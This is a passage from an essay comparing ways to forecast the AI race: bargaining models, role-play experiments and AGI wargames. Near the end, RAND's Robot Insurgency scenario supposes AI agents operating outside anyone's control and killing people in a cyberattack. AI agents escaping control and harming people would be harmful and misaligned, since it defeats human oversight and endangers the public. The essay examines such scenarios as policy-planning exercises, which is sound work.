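s × [P × U(win) + (1 − P) × U(lose)] + (1 − s) × U(win)

Here s is B's salience, P is A's chance of winning if B resists, and each U is how much A values that outcome. The model uses B's salience as the probability that B resists because a party that cares little about the issue will probably give in. P depends on the third parties, each of which backs whichever side is closer to its own position, with a force that depends on its weight and on how much closer that side is. If the developer challenged the security agency, both the chip supplier and the ministry would back the developer, and the supplier would push harder because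 the agency's position is so far from its own.

The program compares this value with the value of leaving B alone, in which case B may stay put or drift towards the median. It then repeats the calculation from B's side. If both parties expect to gain from a confrontation, they clash. If both expect to lose, nothing happens. If A expects to gain and B expects to lose, B moves towards A's position. B moves halfway if its expected loss is half of A's expected gain, and all the way if the loss is at least as large as the gain.

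Each party then chooses among the offers it has received. If the parties that made the offers could enforce them equally well, it accepts the one that requires the smallest change in its position. The program then calculates the new median and starts another round.

One of Bueno de Mesquita's published examples, from 1994, was a forecast of how many years European countries would wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. The model predicted 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the talks dragged on, and the governments settled on 8.83. The weighted mean of the same inputs is 7.4 years, so in this case simulating the bargaining gave a more accurate forecast.

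### Where the 90% comes from

In 1995, Stanley Feder, who spent twenty years as a political analyst at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council, published an assessment of the CIA's experience with the model. The claim that the model is about 90% accurate comes mainly from his work. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) gives the number of forecasts as more than 1,700.

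The government analysts who had supplied the model's inputs served as the baseline, and they were also right about 90% of the time. Kesten Green, whose experiments on forecasting conflicts were described earlier, took this to mean that the model added nothing. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out half of Feder's result. The 90% figure counts forecasts that were "on target", meaning close to the right outcome. Feder also counted "bull's-eyes", forecasts that were exactly right, and these made up about 60% of the model's forecasts and 30% of the analysts'. When the model and the analysts disagreed, Feder found that the model was right.

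So the 90% figure is no evidence that the model beats experts. The bull's-eye figures are, but they are hard to interpret because Bueno de Mesquita concedes that most of the published assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy. A bull's-eye could mean predicting the right policy out of three, or the right ten-point range on a 100-point scale.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for scoring experts' predictions, objected that a high hit rate means little if the questions are easy, such as whether it will rain in Phoenix. A forecaster who always predicts war will also predict every war that happens. Beating individual experts isn't impressive either, since a simple average of their opinions usually does that.

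Bueno de Mesquita answered the point about easy questions by listing some the CIA had asked that few people would have called obvious. They included who would succeed Khomeini, what the Philippines would do about US military bases and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed.

He responded to the charge about false alarms by testing a newer version of the model, which used data from 1980 to predict how democratic about 100 countries would become. The model was wrong about whether a country's form of government would change by 2008 in 8 of 98 cases, while predicting change everywhere would have been wrong in 26. But he ran this test some thirty years later, knowing how the Cold War had ended. Through the 1980s, the model's average error was 16 points out of 100, twice the error from assuming no change, and it became more accurate than that assumption only in the 1990s. Most questions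 about the AI race concern the next few months or years, when assuming no change is hardest to beat.

The claimed accuracy may also reflect selective reporting. The CIA has declassified some of its questions but not the dates it asked them, so outsiders can't check the full list for failures. Bueno de Mesquita points to hundreds of other forecasts that academic journals and books accepted before anyone knew the outcomes. These rule out hindsight, but the authors could still have chosen easy issues.

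### Rebuilding the program

Bueno de Mesquita never published the original code. He told the *New York Times* in 2009 that his former firm owned it, and that his papers explained the mathematics well enough for anyone to build something close to it.

Three researchers at Australia's defence science agency reconstructed the procedure from three decades of publications, in which they found errors and inconsistent formulas (Scholz, Calbert and Smith, 2011, *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*). Their version largely reproduced the car-emissions example. Bueno de Mesquita had published three graphs showing which countries expected to gain or lose by challenging each other. In two of them, every country fell in the same quadrant as in the researchers' results. The third was labelled as the Netherlands but matched their results for Luxembourg, so they concluded that he had mislabelled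 it.

Their results for an example from 1997, however, were "wildly different" from the published ones. They had reproduced the emissions graphs by setting the chance that an unchallenged party stays put at 100%, but Bueno de Mesquita's 2011 article gives 50% as the default. Switching to 50% moved Greece and Belgium into different quadrants.

The median delay in the reconstruction also didn't settle over successive rounds. It was 8.4 years after the first round, 9.9 after each of the next four, and then 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6. An analyst could therefore get answers ranging from 7.4 to 9.9 years by choosing when to stop. Scholz and colleagues judged it premature to adopt the model.

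The emissions data also show that a small change in one estimate can change the result substantially. The weighted median of the countries' opening positions is 7 years, but it would have been 10 if the experts had scored France's salience at 64 instead of 60.

Bueno de Mesquita has since put several versions of his newer model online, including one for students and academic researchers. This partly addresses the complaint about secrecy, but the CIA's accuracy record is for the older program.

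### The test on European Union decisions

*The European Union Decides* (2006), a book by Robert Thomson and others, made the comparison Tetlock wanted between the model and simple averages. The researchers interviewed experts about 162 disputed issues in 66 legislative proposals, such as the wording of health warnings on tobacco. For each issue, they recorded what each member state, the European Commission and the European Parliament wanted, how much each cared, and what the EU decided. They ran competing models on the same data.

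The compromise model, which is just the weighted mean from the licensing example, did best. In *Evidence with insight*, a chapter of the book, Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén report that Bueno de Mesquita's model did much worse than the compromise model and only slightly better than models based on formal voting procedures. In an earlier trial on fewer decisions, Bueno de Mesquita's model had matched or slightly beaten the compromise model, a result they attribute to luck.

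The compromise model performed best but was still not very accurate. Golub (2020), in *Power in the European Union*, notes that it typically missed by 17 to 27 points out of 100, and that a plain average of the positions, ignoring influence and salience, did just as well.

Bueno de Mesquita replied that the EU was the wrong place to test a model of coercion. Its members bargain with each other repeatedly, trade favours and prefer unanimous decisions even when a majority would be enough. Schneider and colleagues explain the model's poor performance in much the same way. Bueno de Mesquita therefore chose 37 issues on which the EU had no existing policy to fall back on, expecting harder bargaining there. He also introduced his newer model, which lets parties bluff and learn about each other. It adds a fourth input, resolve, which measures how firmly a party would stick to its position rather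 than accept a deal. Experts had estimated resolve for only nine further issues, so he gave every party a middling score of 50 on all the others.

The table shows the average error in points out of 100, with all parties given equal influence.

| Issues | Older model | Newer model | Weighted median at the start | Weighted mean at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with estimates of resolve | 21.5 | 8.9 | 29.4 | 11.8 |
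| 37 with no existing policy | 29.4 | 16.9 | 19.8 | 19.4 |
| All 162 | 30.2 | 22.8 | 28.2 | 22.5 |

The reply is more convincing for the newer model than for the older one. On all 162 issues, the older model's simulated bargaining made its forecasts slightly worse than the weighted median it started from. On the 37 issues that were supposed to suit it, the older model was still about ten points worse than the weighted mean. The newer model beat the weighted mean on those 37 issues and on the nine with full data, and roughly tied with it overall. This is encouraging, but nine issues are very few, and the model's inventor ran the test after the decisions were known. A rival bargaining model in Schneider, Finke and Bailer's *Bargaining Power in the European Union* (2010) had an average error of 19.5 on the full set, lower than either version.

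The newer model also depends heavily on the experts' estimates of resolve. When Bueno de Mesquita replaced those estimates with 50 for everyone on the nine issues, the average error rose from 8.9 to 22.2, nearly twice that of the weighted mean.

### What the model would need for AI

None of these tests involved AI, but some AI decisions fit the model's format. An analyst can place licensing rules and limits on chip exports on a scale, and a manageable number of parties argue over them. An analyst could also model a company's pause as a dispute among executives, investors and safety staff over how many weeks it should last.

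Those parties are hard to score from outside. To forecast OpenAI's delay of September 2026, an analyst would have needed to know how strongly the worried researchers felt and how much influence they had with Sam Altman, and few people outside the company could have known this.

Even the list of parties to a decision by the Chinese leadership is uncertain. An analyst would have to decide whether the military, the economic ministries, the internet regulator and the leading AI companies each have a say, and then estimate what each is asking for while they are still arguing. Official statements mostly give the agreed position afterwards. The best sources would be people who deal with these bodies regularly, such as former officials and business partners, questioned separately so that they don't repeat each other.

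The experts who supply a model's inputs might disagree widely. Golub reports that when researchers asked 18 informants to rate the power of EU institutions from 0 to 100, their scores for the Commission under one legislative procedure ran from 10 to 100, although its formal powers are set out in public treaties. To deal with such uncertainty, Bueno de Mesquita runs the model many times with varied inputs and reports a range of outcomes. This shows how much the experts' disagreements affect the forecast, but it can't correct an error they all share. If every expert wrongly believed that China's military wanted an all-out race, the range could be narrow and still exclude what actually happened.

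With inputs this poor, the weighted mean is the safer choice unless the talks might fail. The mean always predicts a compromise, and the European data can't show how often that would be wrong, because the researchers included only proposals that ended in a decision. The simulation can predict a breakdown. In his 2009 book, Bueno de Mesquita correctly forecast that the Copenhagen climate summit would fail, contrary to the prevailing view when he wrote it. For an AI treaty, whether governments will agree at all may matter more than where on the scale they would settle.

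## The case for role-play: acting out the conflict

Game-theory models need payoffs, and bargaining models need estimates of how much influence each party has and how much the issue matters to it. A role-play, or simulated interaction, needs only a page or so about the dispute and a few people willing to act it out.

In 1999 New Zealand's government split its state electricity generator into three companies. A private competitor, Contact Energy, wanted to know how the new companies would behave, so its executives role-played those companies' managers. The result contradicted what the executives believed about the market, and they ignored it. They then tried game theory, which didn't help. One of Contact's managers later told Kesten Green that the role-play "had already foretold the future", and ignoring it had hurt the company.

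People tend to remember the exercises that matched later events, so one such example is weak evidence. Green's experiments are better evidence because he counted the failures too.

### Running a session

One of Green's cases was a strike by nurses. Management had offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had already given to intensive-care nurses and junior doctors. The role-play went as follows:

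1. Every player received a single role, such as union negotiator, and then read a short description of the dispute.
2. The players formed groups of five, with two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. They put on name badges and introduced themselves in character.
3. The two sides agreed on a time and place to meet. They could improvise as long as they stayed true to their roles. Any group that hadn't settled after 30 minutes had to accept the mediator's help, which mimicked a new employment law.
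4. At the end, each player marked the option on a printed list that matched the group's decision. Players who ran out of time marked what they thought the group would have decided.

Most groups needed 45 minutes to an hour. Green had 22 groups role-play the dispute, and 18 reached the same settlement as the real negotiators.

Green disguised most of his cases, and dropped the forecasts of people who recognized them, because those people might remember how the dispute ended. Disguise may also help with future decisions, even though nobody can remember their outcomes, because a student who knows they are playing Sam Altman may imitate newspaper accounts of him instead of responding to the other players.

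In *Role Playing* (2001), J. Scott Armstrong recommends running about ten sessions, half of them with a second description of the dispute, to check whether the wording affects the result. (He is a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, not the Armstrong who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*.) He says players should read their roles before the description, because an experiment with a legal case found that reading them afterwards changed the outcomes. Costumes and elaborate sets add little, and the money is better spent on more sessions. Armstrong doesn't know whether players should act as they themselves would in that position or as they think the real person would. He suggests trying both and trusting the forecast less if the results differ.

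### Reactions to reactions

Suppose one AI company pauses training and asks a rival to do the same. The rival may ask for proof, the first company may offer to let inspectors in, and the rival may then insist that a third company join. With three plausible replies at each of four steps, the talks could go 81 different ways. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time at each step will predict the whole sequence only 41% of the time.

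Armstrong argues for role-play because it simulates this chain of actions and reactions. Each player only has to respond to what the other side has just said, which is much easier than foreseeing the whole sequence.

Meeting face to face can also change what people are willing to do. Armstrong tested this with the case of Panalba, a drug made by Upjohn. US regulators wanted it withdrawn because scientists had judged it unsafe. When Armstrong asked 71 people what they personally would do, only 2% said they would keep selling the drug and fight the ban. Other researchers asked 44 people to imagine they were board members voting without attending the meeting, and 39% voted to withdraw the drug. But when these researchers had subjects meet and act as boards, no board withdrew it. Armstrong ran the role-play with 83 boards in 12 countries. None withdrew the drug, and 76% chose to fight the ban,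 as Upjohn had done.

Thinking hard about the other side's position takes less effort than acting out the conflict, and Armstrong tested whether it changes people's predictions. He gave 48 pairs of people the role descriptions for two disputes and asked them to discuss each dispute from the decision-makers' point of view before predicting the outcome. Their predictions were almost identical to those of pairs who had never seen the roles.

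Role thinking means imagining oneself in the other party's position without acting anything out. Green and Armstrong (2011) tested it on nine conflicts in *Role thinking*. They collected 101 forecasts from 27 postgraduates at a naval college, whom they counted as experts, and 107 from 103 second-year university students. The experts were right 31% of the time and the students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Role-players had been right 60% of the time on the same conflicts, though in earlier sessions rather than a side-by-side experiment. Analysts of the AI race who try to see a decision as Beijing sees it are using role thinking, and these results suggest it will improve their forecasts very little.

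### Green's two experiments

In his 2002 experiment, Green compared three methods on six conflicts. He wrote to 558 game theorists, and 21 of them supplied 99 forecasts. Another 290 people made 207 forecasts using unaided judgement, and 933 people took part in 158 role-plays, most of which Armstrong had run in earlier research. The game theorists were right 37% of the time, the unaided forecasters 28% and the role-players 64%.

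The game theorists' lead over unaided judgement came entirely from the Panalba case, where 84% of them were right, compared with 76% of the role-players. When Armstrong (2002) left Panalba out in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, the game theorists' hit rate dropped to 28%, about the same as guessing, while the role-players still scored 61%. Upjohn's board made the Panalba decision without meeting the other side. Green cites the economist Herbert Gintis, who argued that people behave more like the self-interested players of economic theory in anonymous markets than in strategic dealings with each other. An AI company that privately decides to release a model despite a regulator's warning resembles Upjohn's board, so a game theorist might forecast such a decision as well as a role-play would.

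In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) dropped Panalba and added three conflicts: an employee's complaint about a new pay scale, a takeover battle between two US telephone companies, and a dispute between Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts for all eight conflicts.

| Conflict | Guessing | Students, unaided | Game theorists | Student role-players |
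|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand 55% of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker proposes to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company considers new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's complaint about pay scale | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
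| Iraq and Syria dispute river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The averages give each conflict equal weight and cover 354 unaided forecasts, 101 forecasts by game theorists, and 105 role-plays. The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally accurate, the chance of this would be 1 in 256.

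Green also reports that role-play reduced error by 47% compared with the game theorists. The error is the percentage of forecasts that were wrong, and the reduction is

(game theorists' error − role-players' error) / game theorists' error

In the supermarket case, the game theorists were wrong 77% of the time and the role-players 25%, so role-play reduced errors by 52/77, or 68%. In the artists' case the reduction was 24%, and the average over the eight conflicts was 47%. For comparison, Armstrong puts the gain from combining several forecasts, one of the most useful techniques in forecasting, at about 12%. In Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, he described the improvement from role-play as the largest he had seen in a career that began in 1960.

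A single role-play was still wrong 38% of the time. Green therefore took the most common decision across the role-plays of each conflict as the forecast. That forecast was right in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was right in only three. In the telephone takeover, four of the ten groups reached the real decision, but it was still the most common result.

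Combining the groups' decisions into one forecast helps only when groups reach the real decision more often than any other. In the artists' case, only 4 of the 14 groups had the government give in completely, as it really did, and a partial concession was more common. Running the role-play a thousand more times would probably have made the wrong forecast look more certain. Eight conflicts are also too few to estimate precisely how often the combined forecast is right, because seven correct out of eight is consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from about 53% to 98%.

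Other methods were less accurate on Green's conflicts. In his doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), Green reports that experts using structured analogies were right 45% of the time, and experts using unaided judgement about a third of the time.

### The only conflict between governments

Seven of the eight conflicts involved employees, companies, artists or football players. Only the water dispute was between governments, so it is the most relevant to forecasts about the United States and China.

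In 1975 Syria was filling the reservoir behind its dam on the Euphrates, which cut the flow of water to Iraq. Iraq threatened to bomb the dam, and both countries massed troops on their border. Saudi Arabia then invited them to talks. Forecasters had to predict whether Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water, which is what happened.

Nine of the ten role-plays (90%) ended that way, and six of the eight game theorists (75%) predicted it. With so few forecasts, role-play would come out at least this far ahead about four times in ten even if the two methods were equally accurate.

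The question was also relatively easy. Half of the unaided students got it right, and so would anyone who assumed that most threats of war aren't carried out. Forecasters of the AI race need to know whether role-players can distinguish a serious threat to attack a data centre from a bluff, and one dispute that ended peacefully can't show that. A better test would include disputes in which a government carried out its threat.

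Armstrong also expects role-play to work best for conflicts between two parties, because disputes among many are hard to reproduce. His evidence comes from mock conventions at which students at Washington and Lee University tried to predict a US party's presidential candidate. Up to 1984, they were right 13 times out of 18. But in the 12 cases that also had opinion polls, the students and the polls were each right 8 times. An American offer to China might therefore suit role-play better than a treaty conference with thirty delegations.

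### Did Green test game theory?

After the 2002 experiment, Paul Goodwin and a group including Ido Erev and Alvin Roth suggested that game theorists might do better on other types of conflict. Green looked for studies in which game theorists had made predictions about real conflicts, and chose his three new cases to fit the types of conflict he found, such as newcomers entering a market and disputes over a shared resource. The game theorists improved from 26% on the five older conflicts to 39% on the new ones, but the role-players scored 63%.

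Green also checked whether he had picked conflicts that game theorists found hard. Role-play reduced error by 49% on the four conflicts that were easiest for them and by 45% on the four hardest, so the difficulty of the cases doesn't explain role-play's advantage.

A more serious problem is that the game theorists may have used very little game theory. They spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict in the 2002 experiment, including reading time. Green asked five economics students to rate, from 0 to 10, how far the game theorists' explanations for their forecasts applied game theory. The average rating was 2.2. Forecasts that showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48% of the time and the others 33%, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

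Green replies that the game theorists knew he was testing game theory, so if they didn't use it they must have thought it unhelpful or too much work. Their results also didn't improve with experience or time spent. He concedes, though, that nobody has formally tested game theory itself, as opposed to the judgement of people who know it. His results are therefore little evidence of whether a role-play would beat a detailed model like Fudenberg and Koh's. Several game theorists declined to take part because they didn't think their theory could predict what real people would do.

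Gary Bolton, an economist who supplied forecasts for Green's second experiment, objected that designing a role-play already requires game theory. *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016) summarises his objection. Bolton is partly right, because the designer has to decide who the parties are, what they want and what they can do. A role-play that leaves out an important party will be as misleading as a model that leaves it out. But the designer doesn't have to put numbers on the payoffs or choose among several equilibria, which are the steps where models of the AI race depend most on guesswork.

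Wright suggested that role-players might do well because they hear one another's arguments. He proposed stopping a role-play shortly before the end and asking the players to predict the real outcome. If their predictions were as accurate as the decisions of groups that finished, a forecaster could use both predictions and decisions from each session.

### Who ran the tests, and who wrote the options

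Armstrong also answered the complaint that 21 game theorists were too few for the 2002 experiment. He said surveys of experts need only 5 to 20 people, because each expert draws on knowledge of how many others behave. To check whether one odd case had produced the result, he removed each of the remaining five conflicts in turn. The role-players' average accuracy stayed between 56% and 69%, and the game theorists' between 22% and 33%.

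Many people doubt that students can stand in for experienced negotiators. Green and Armstrong asked 77 people, including academics, police educators and conflict managers, how accurate they expected each method to be. The median answers were 50% for game theorists and 40% for novice role-players, so the results surprised most of them. Armstrong cites a 1977 review that found similar results from experts and novices in political role-plays. Green's evidence on this is limited. He recruited professional negotiators and mediators for two of the nurses' groups, and neither group settled in 90 minutes, though both named the real settlement as the likely result. These findings don't establish that students behave like heads of government.

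The objection that all the evidence comes from one small circle is harder to dismiss. Armstrong ran most of the role-plays in the 2002 experiment, reviewed its methods and worked with Green on later studies. He also expected reviewers to reject the paper because it challenged existing beliefs, so he got the editor's permission to promise Green that the *International Journal of Forecasting* would publish it if Green responded reasonably to their concerns. Both men expected role-play to do well and could have influenced the players without meaning to. Armstrong thinks this unlikely, because people in experiments seem to care more about looking good than about pleasing the experimenter. Still, he wanted someone who believed in game theory to repeat the study, and Green agreed in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that this would be valuable.

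There appears to be no independent replication. The 2005 and 2011 studies used new conflicts or new participants, but they came from the same researchers. Until another team gets similar results, 62% is best treated as a promising figure from one research programme.

The lists of options also made the task easier than real forecasting. For six of the eight conflicts, Green or Armstrong wrote the list after the conflict had ended. Someone who knows the outcome will include it. A forecaster of the AI race has to write the list in advance and could leave out the choice a company eventually makes.

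The wording of the options can also affect which forecasters appear to be right. In the football dispute, the options included a short, a medium and a long strike, and the players went on a long one. Of the game theorists, 88% predicted a strike, but only 29% predicted a long one and were scored as correct. The role-players scored 60%. Armstrong's 2001 chapter, however, gives 60% as the share of role-plays that led to a strike, without mentioning its length. If that figure covers strikes of any length, the game theorists did better at predicting whether the players would strike, which is what most people would ask.

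Green tried a measure that gives credit for near misses. Five people rated how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10. The role-players' forecasts averaged 6.6 and the game theorists' 4.3, against 4.1 for guessing. So strict scoring of near misses doesn't explain the overall result. However, in three of the conflicts, including the water dispute, most raters thought no option fully matched what had happened.

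The football dispute also provides a rare example of a forecast published before the event. Armstrong's prediction of a strike appeared in the *Philadelphia Inquirer* on 8 July 1982, and the players later walked out. At the time, an insurance company was selling strike cover on the assumption that a strike was much less likely than he predicted.

### Ten runs on a pause

Suppose company A pauses training for two months, and an analyst wants to know whether company B will announce a matching pause within 30 days. Two people play A's chief executive and head of safety, and two play B's chief executive and head of research. The analyst runs the role-play ten times with new players each time. B announces a matching pause in six runs.

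Armstrong would read this as a 60% chance. Ten runs are a small sample, though, and the analyst can calculate a 95% interval with a standard formula:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of runs in which B paused, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96. With p at 0.6 and n at 10, the interval is 31% to 83%. The analyst can say that a matching pause is a serious possibility, but not whether it is more likely than not.

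More runs narrow the interval. If B still paused in 60% of them, 40 runs would give an interval of 45% to 74%, and 100 runs would give 50% to 69%. By Green's estimates, writing the description takes an expert about 40 hours, and each run with six students costs about as much as one expert hour. Ten runs would then cost as much as 50 expert hours, and 100 runs would cost as much as 140, which a government or a frontier developer could afford.

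Even 100 runs would show only how people like these players behave when they read this description. Suppose B has secretly trained a model well ahead of A's, and its executives want to release it before A resumes training. The analyst doesn't know this, so the description leaves it out, and all 100 groups negotiate without it. More runs narrow the interval without bringing the forecast closer to what B will do. The players might also settle in an hour what real executives would discuss for weeks with investors, lawyers and government officials. B might also pause one training run while speeding up another, which a yes-or-no list can't record.

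Green's table allows a rough check on whether the share of runs works as a probability. The score for each conflict is 1 minus the share of forecasts that named the real decision, squared, so lower is better. The average is 0.18 for the role-players, 0.53 for the game theorists and 0.52 for someone who gives every option an equal chance. This isn't a full Brier score, because it ignores the probabilities given to decisions that weren't made. On this score, the role-players' shares were far more informative than equal odds. But they were well short of certainty even when the combined forecast was right, so six runs out of ten doesn't justify a confident "yes".

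Role-play is especially useful for conditional forecasts. The analyst can run ten more sessions with the same description, except that A keeps training. If B pauses in two of those sessions, compared with six when A pauses, A's pause seems to make a difference. The evidence would still be weak, because a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear about one time in twelve even if A's pause had no effect on the players.

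The analyst can rule out a shared response to the same accident by including the accident in both descriptions and randomly assigning players to the two versions. Any difference beyond chance must then come from A's pause, at least among the players.

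## The case for wargames: exercises built around the AI race

Green's role-players settled a single dispute in about an hour, and nothing outside the room changed while they talked. A race to AGI would probably last for years. The technology would keep improving, voters might replace the US president halfway through, and each move would change what the other side could do next. Wargame designers try to build these changes into the exercise.

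They also argue that a game can reveal reactions that an analyst working alone would miss. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door Sino-American crisis simulation that he helped organise. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. An analyst in Washington would probably have read the move as restraint and predicted a calm reply. A pause in AI training could go wrong in the same way if Beijing took it as cover for a secret project.

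### From role-play to wargame

Unlike a simulated interaction, a wargame about AI usually has several turns and rules for how quickly the technology improves. An adjudicator decides whether a cyberattack succeeds or a bill passes Congress. Organisers also tend to look for players who know the subject, whereas most of Green's role-players were students.

These additions make the exercise more like the AI race, but they also make the result depend more on the designers. In Green's role-play of the nurses' dispute, the players reached the settlement themselves, whereas in a wargame the adjudicator decides whether a player's attempt to steal a rival's model succeeds.

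RAND recommends games for problems where analysts don't yet know which factors matter or how they affect each other. Players in an open-ended game can invent options that a game theorist would have to list before starting. RAND also expects the US government to make much of its AGI policy in response to crises, because the effects of AGI are too uncertain to plan for in detail. If so, how officials handle a simulated crisis may be a clue to how they would handle a real one.

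An article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, distinguishes analytic wargames from those meant for teaching or exploration. Analytic wargames are designed like experiments, with controlled variables and enough runs to test a hypothesis statistically. The main exercises on the AI race so far have been for teaching, exploration or crisis preparation.

### The rules of Intelligence Rising

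Intelligence Rising, which grew out of role-plays at research institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, is the most thoroughly described of these exercises. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Games lasted four to five hours on average and usually had 8 to 12 players.

The players typically form four teams: the US government, the Chinese government, an American technology company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. Each turn represents two years and goes as follows:

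1. Every team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and decides what AI research to pursue. It can keep either choice secret.
2. Once all the teams have committed themselves, the facilitator works out the results together. These depend on the facilitator's judgement, dice, and each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power.
3. Research moves a team up a technology tree with four levels. New applications cause problems such as disinformation, which reduce global stability unless somebody deals with them.

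At the top level, a team can build "radically transformative AI", the designers' term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team a chance to delay deployment. If the team went ahead, a dice roll determined whether the system was safe.

### What the players did

When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They spent a good deal of time telling governments how important safety was, but put most of their own research effort into more powerful systems. Near the end of the game, they rushed to catch up on safety or tried to get governments to pay for it. Facilitators never saw a team delay deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players were already worried about AI before the game.

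Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or of secret research methods was among the most common events. Players who had led for most of the game often discovered near the end that they had neglected security and lost their advantage. Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, which made theft especially tempting.

Players on the Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns planning together at one table without being told to. American companies usually sided with the US government but often wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation, and they acted without the government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. Full nationalisation was more common in China, while the US tended to form partnerships that left companies in control of deployment.

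Government players mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation and data governance when companies were close to automating much of the workforce. Global stability, which started at 7 out of 10, could fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Government players often struggled to think of effective regulation, although games are supposed to bring out new options.

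Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and when one did, at least one party usually cheated. Quite a few games ended with the second-place bloc attacking the leader to stop it from deploying its system. In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take over its chip factories. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development but did not stop it.

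Things went best when the teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. Pausing before anyone reached AGI often prevented catastrophe, although the facilitators thought such caution might be unrealistic.

They also observed that building up military power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest this may be because the other teams could see the military build-up, while cyber power often grew in secret. Hidden progress also undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

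### Three people's recollections

All of these findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and co-wrote the article. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. A fourth author, who hadn't run any of the games, gave them their old forms to refresh their memories. Each facilitator then listed recurring patterns, and the three sorted their lists into groups together.

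They had been sharing their observations for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also mostly describe how often something happened with phrases like "in most games" instead of counts. A reader can't tell whether "usually at least one defection" means six agreements out of ten or nine out of ten. People are also likely to remember a dramatic betrayal better than a treaty that held.

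The observation that no team delayed deployment is more reliable, because a facilitator is unlikely to have forgotten an exception. If 40 games reached that decision and no team delayed, we can be 95% confident that the chance of a delay in another such game is below about 7%. This applies only to games with the same rules and similar players.

### RAND's crisis meetings

The exercises in RAND's "Day After AGI" series are shorter and simpler. Rich Girven, of RAND, describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness". By October 2025, his team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios.

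A session takes two hours, and the ten to sixteen players don't have to prepare. They usually play senior US officials at a National Security Council meeting, with the facilitator as national security adviser. They hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss options drawn up by their staffs and decide what to recommend to the president. The crisis then changes, and they discuss it again. Players represent their department's interests but don't imitate the person who runs it.

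RAND writes both stages of the crisis in advance, and nobody plays China or an AI company. The exercises can therefore suggest what American officials might advise, but not how Beijing would respond.

Two Moonshots is the scenario closest to a capabilities race. In six sessions, players learned that the Chinese Communist Party planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then said it had reached what it considered AGI and asked for government support. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and some options involved giving AI companies access to classified data.

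RAND reports that the players disagreed about China. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. The same two concerns drive Abraham and colleagues' model. The exercises suggest that a forecaster should find out which concern worries a president's advisers more.

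In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players don't learn until the second turn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025 with 50 players in total, 17 of them current or former government officials and 33 of them analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one session, 9 of the 12 players were junior analysts, and in another, all 11 came from government.

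The players' advice depended on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. Even a forecaster who fully understood these officials' values could get their advice wrong by misjudging whom they would blame.

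A third scenario, Viral Uplift, begins with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. The virus causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND reports that across ten exercises with 119 participants, the players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them. So a forecaster shouldn't assume that a disaster involving AI would lead Washington to restrict AI companies.

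RAND Europe used the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in each session. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, to carry out cyberattacks. The model's developer had the government's public backing and funding. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and weights anyone could download.

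The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They also found it hard to act against FlowGPT's developer, because that would have meant admitting the government had backed a company it couldn't control. By the second turn, pressure on one company was no longer enough. The officials wanted clear thresholds for declaring a crisis, and their own experts to evaluate AI models so they wouldn't have to rely on what the developer told them.

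### An exercise with a player for the AI

The AI Futures Project developed its own tabletop exercise. *AI 2027*, a detailed story presented as its forecasters' best guess about how the race might go, drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

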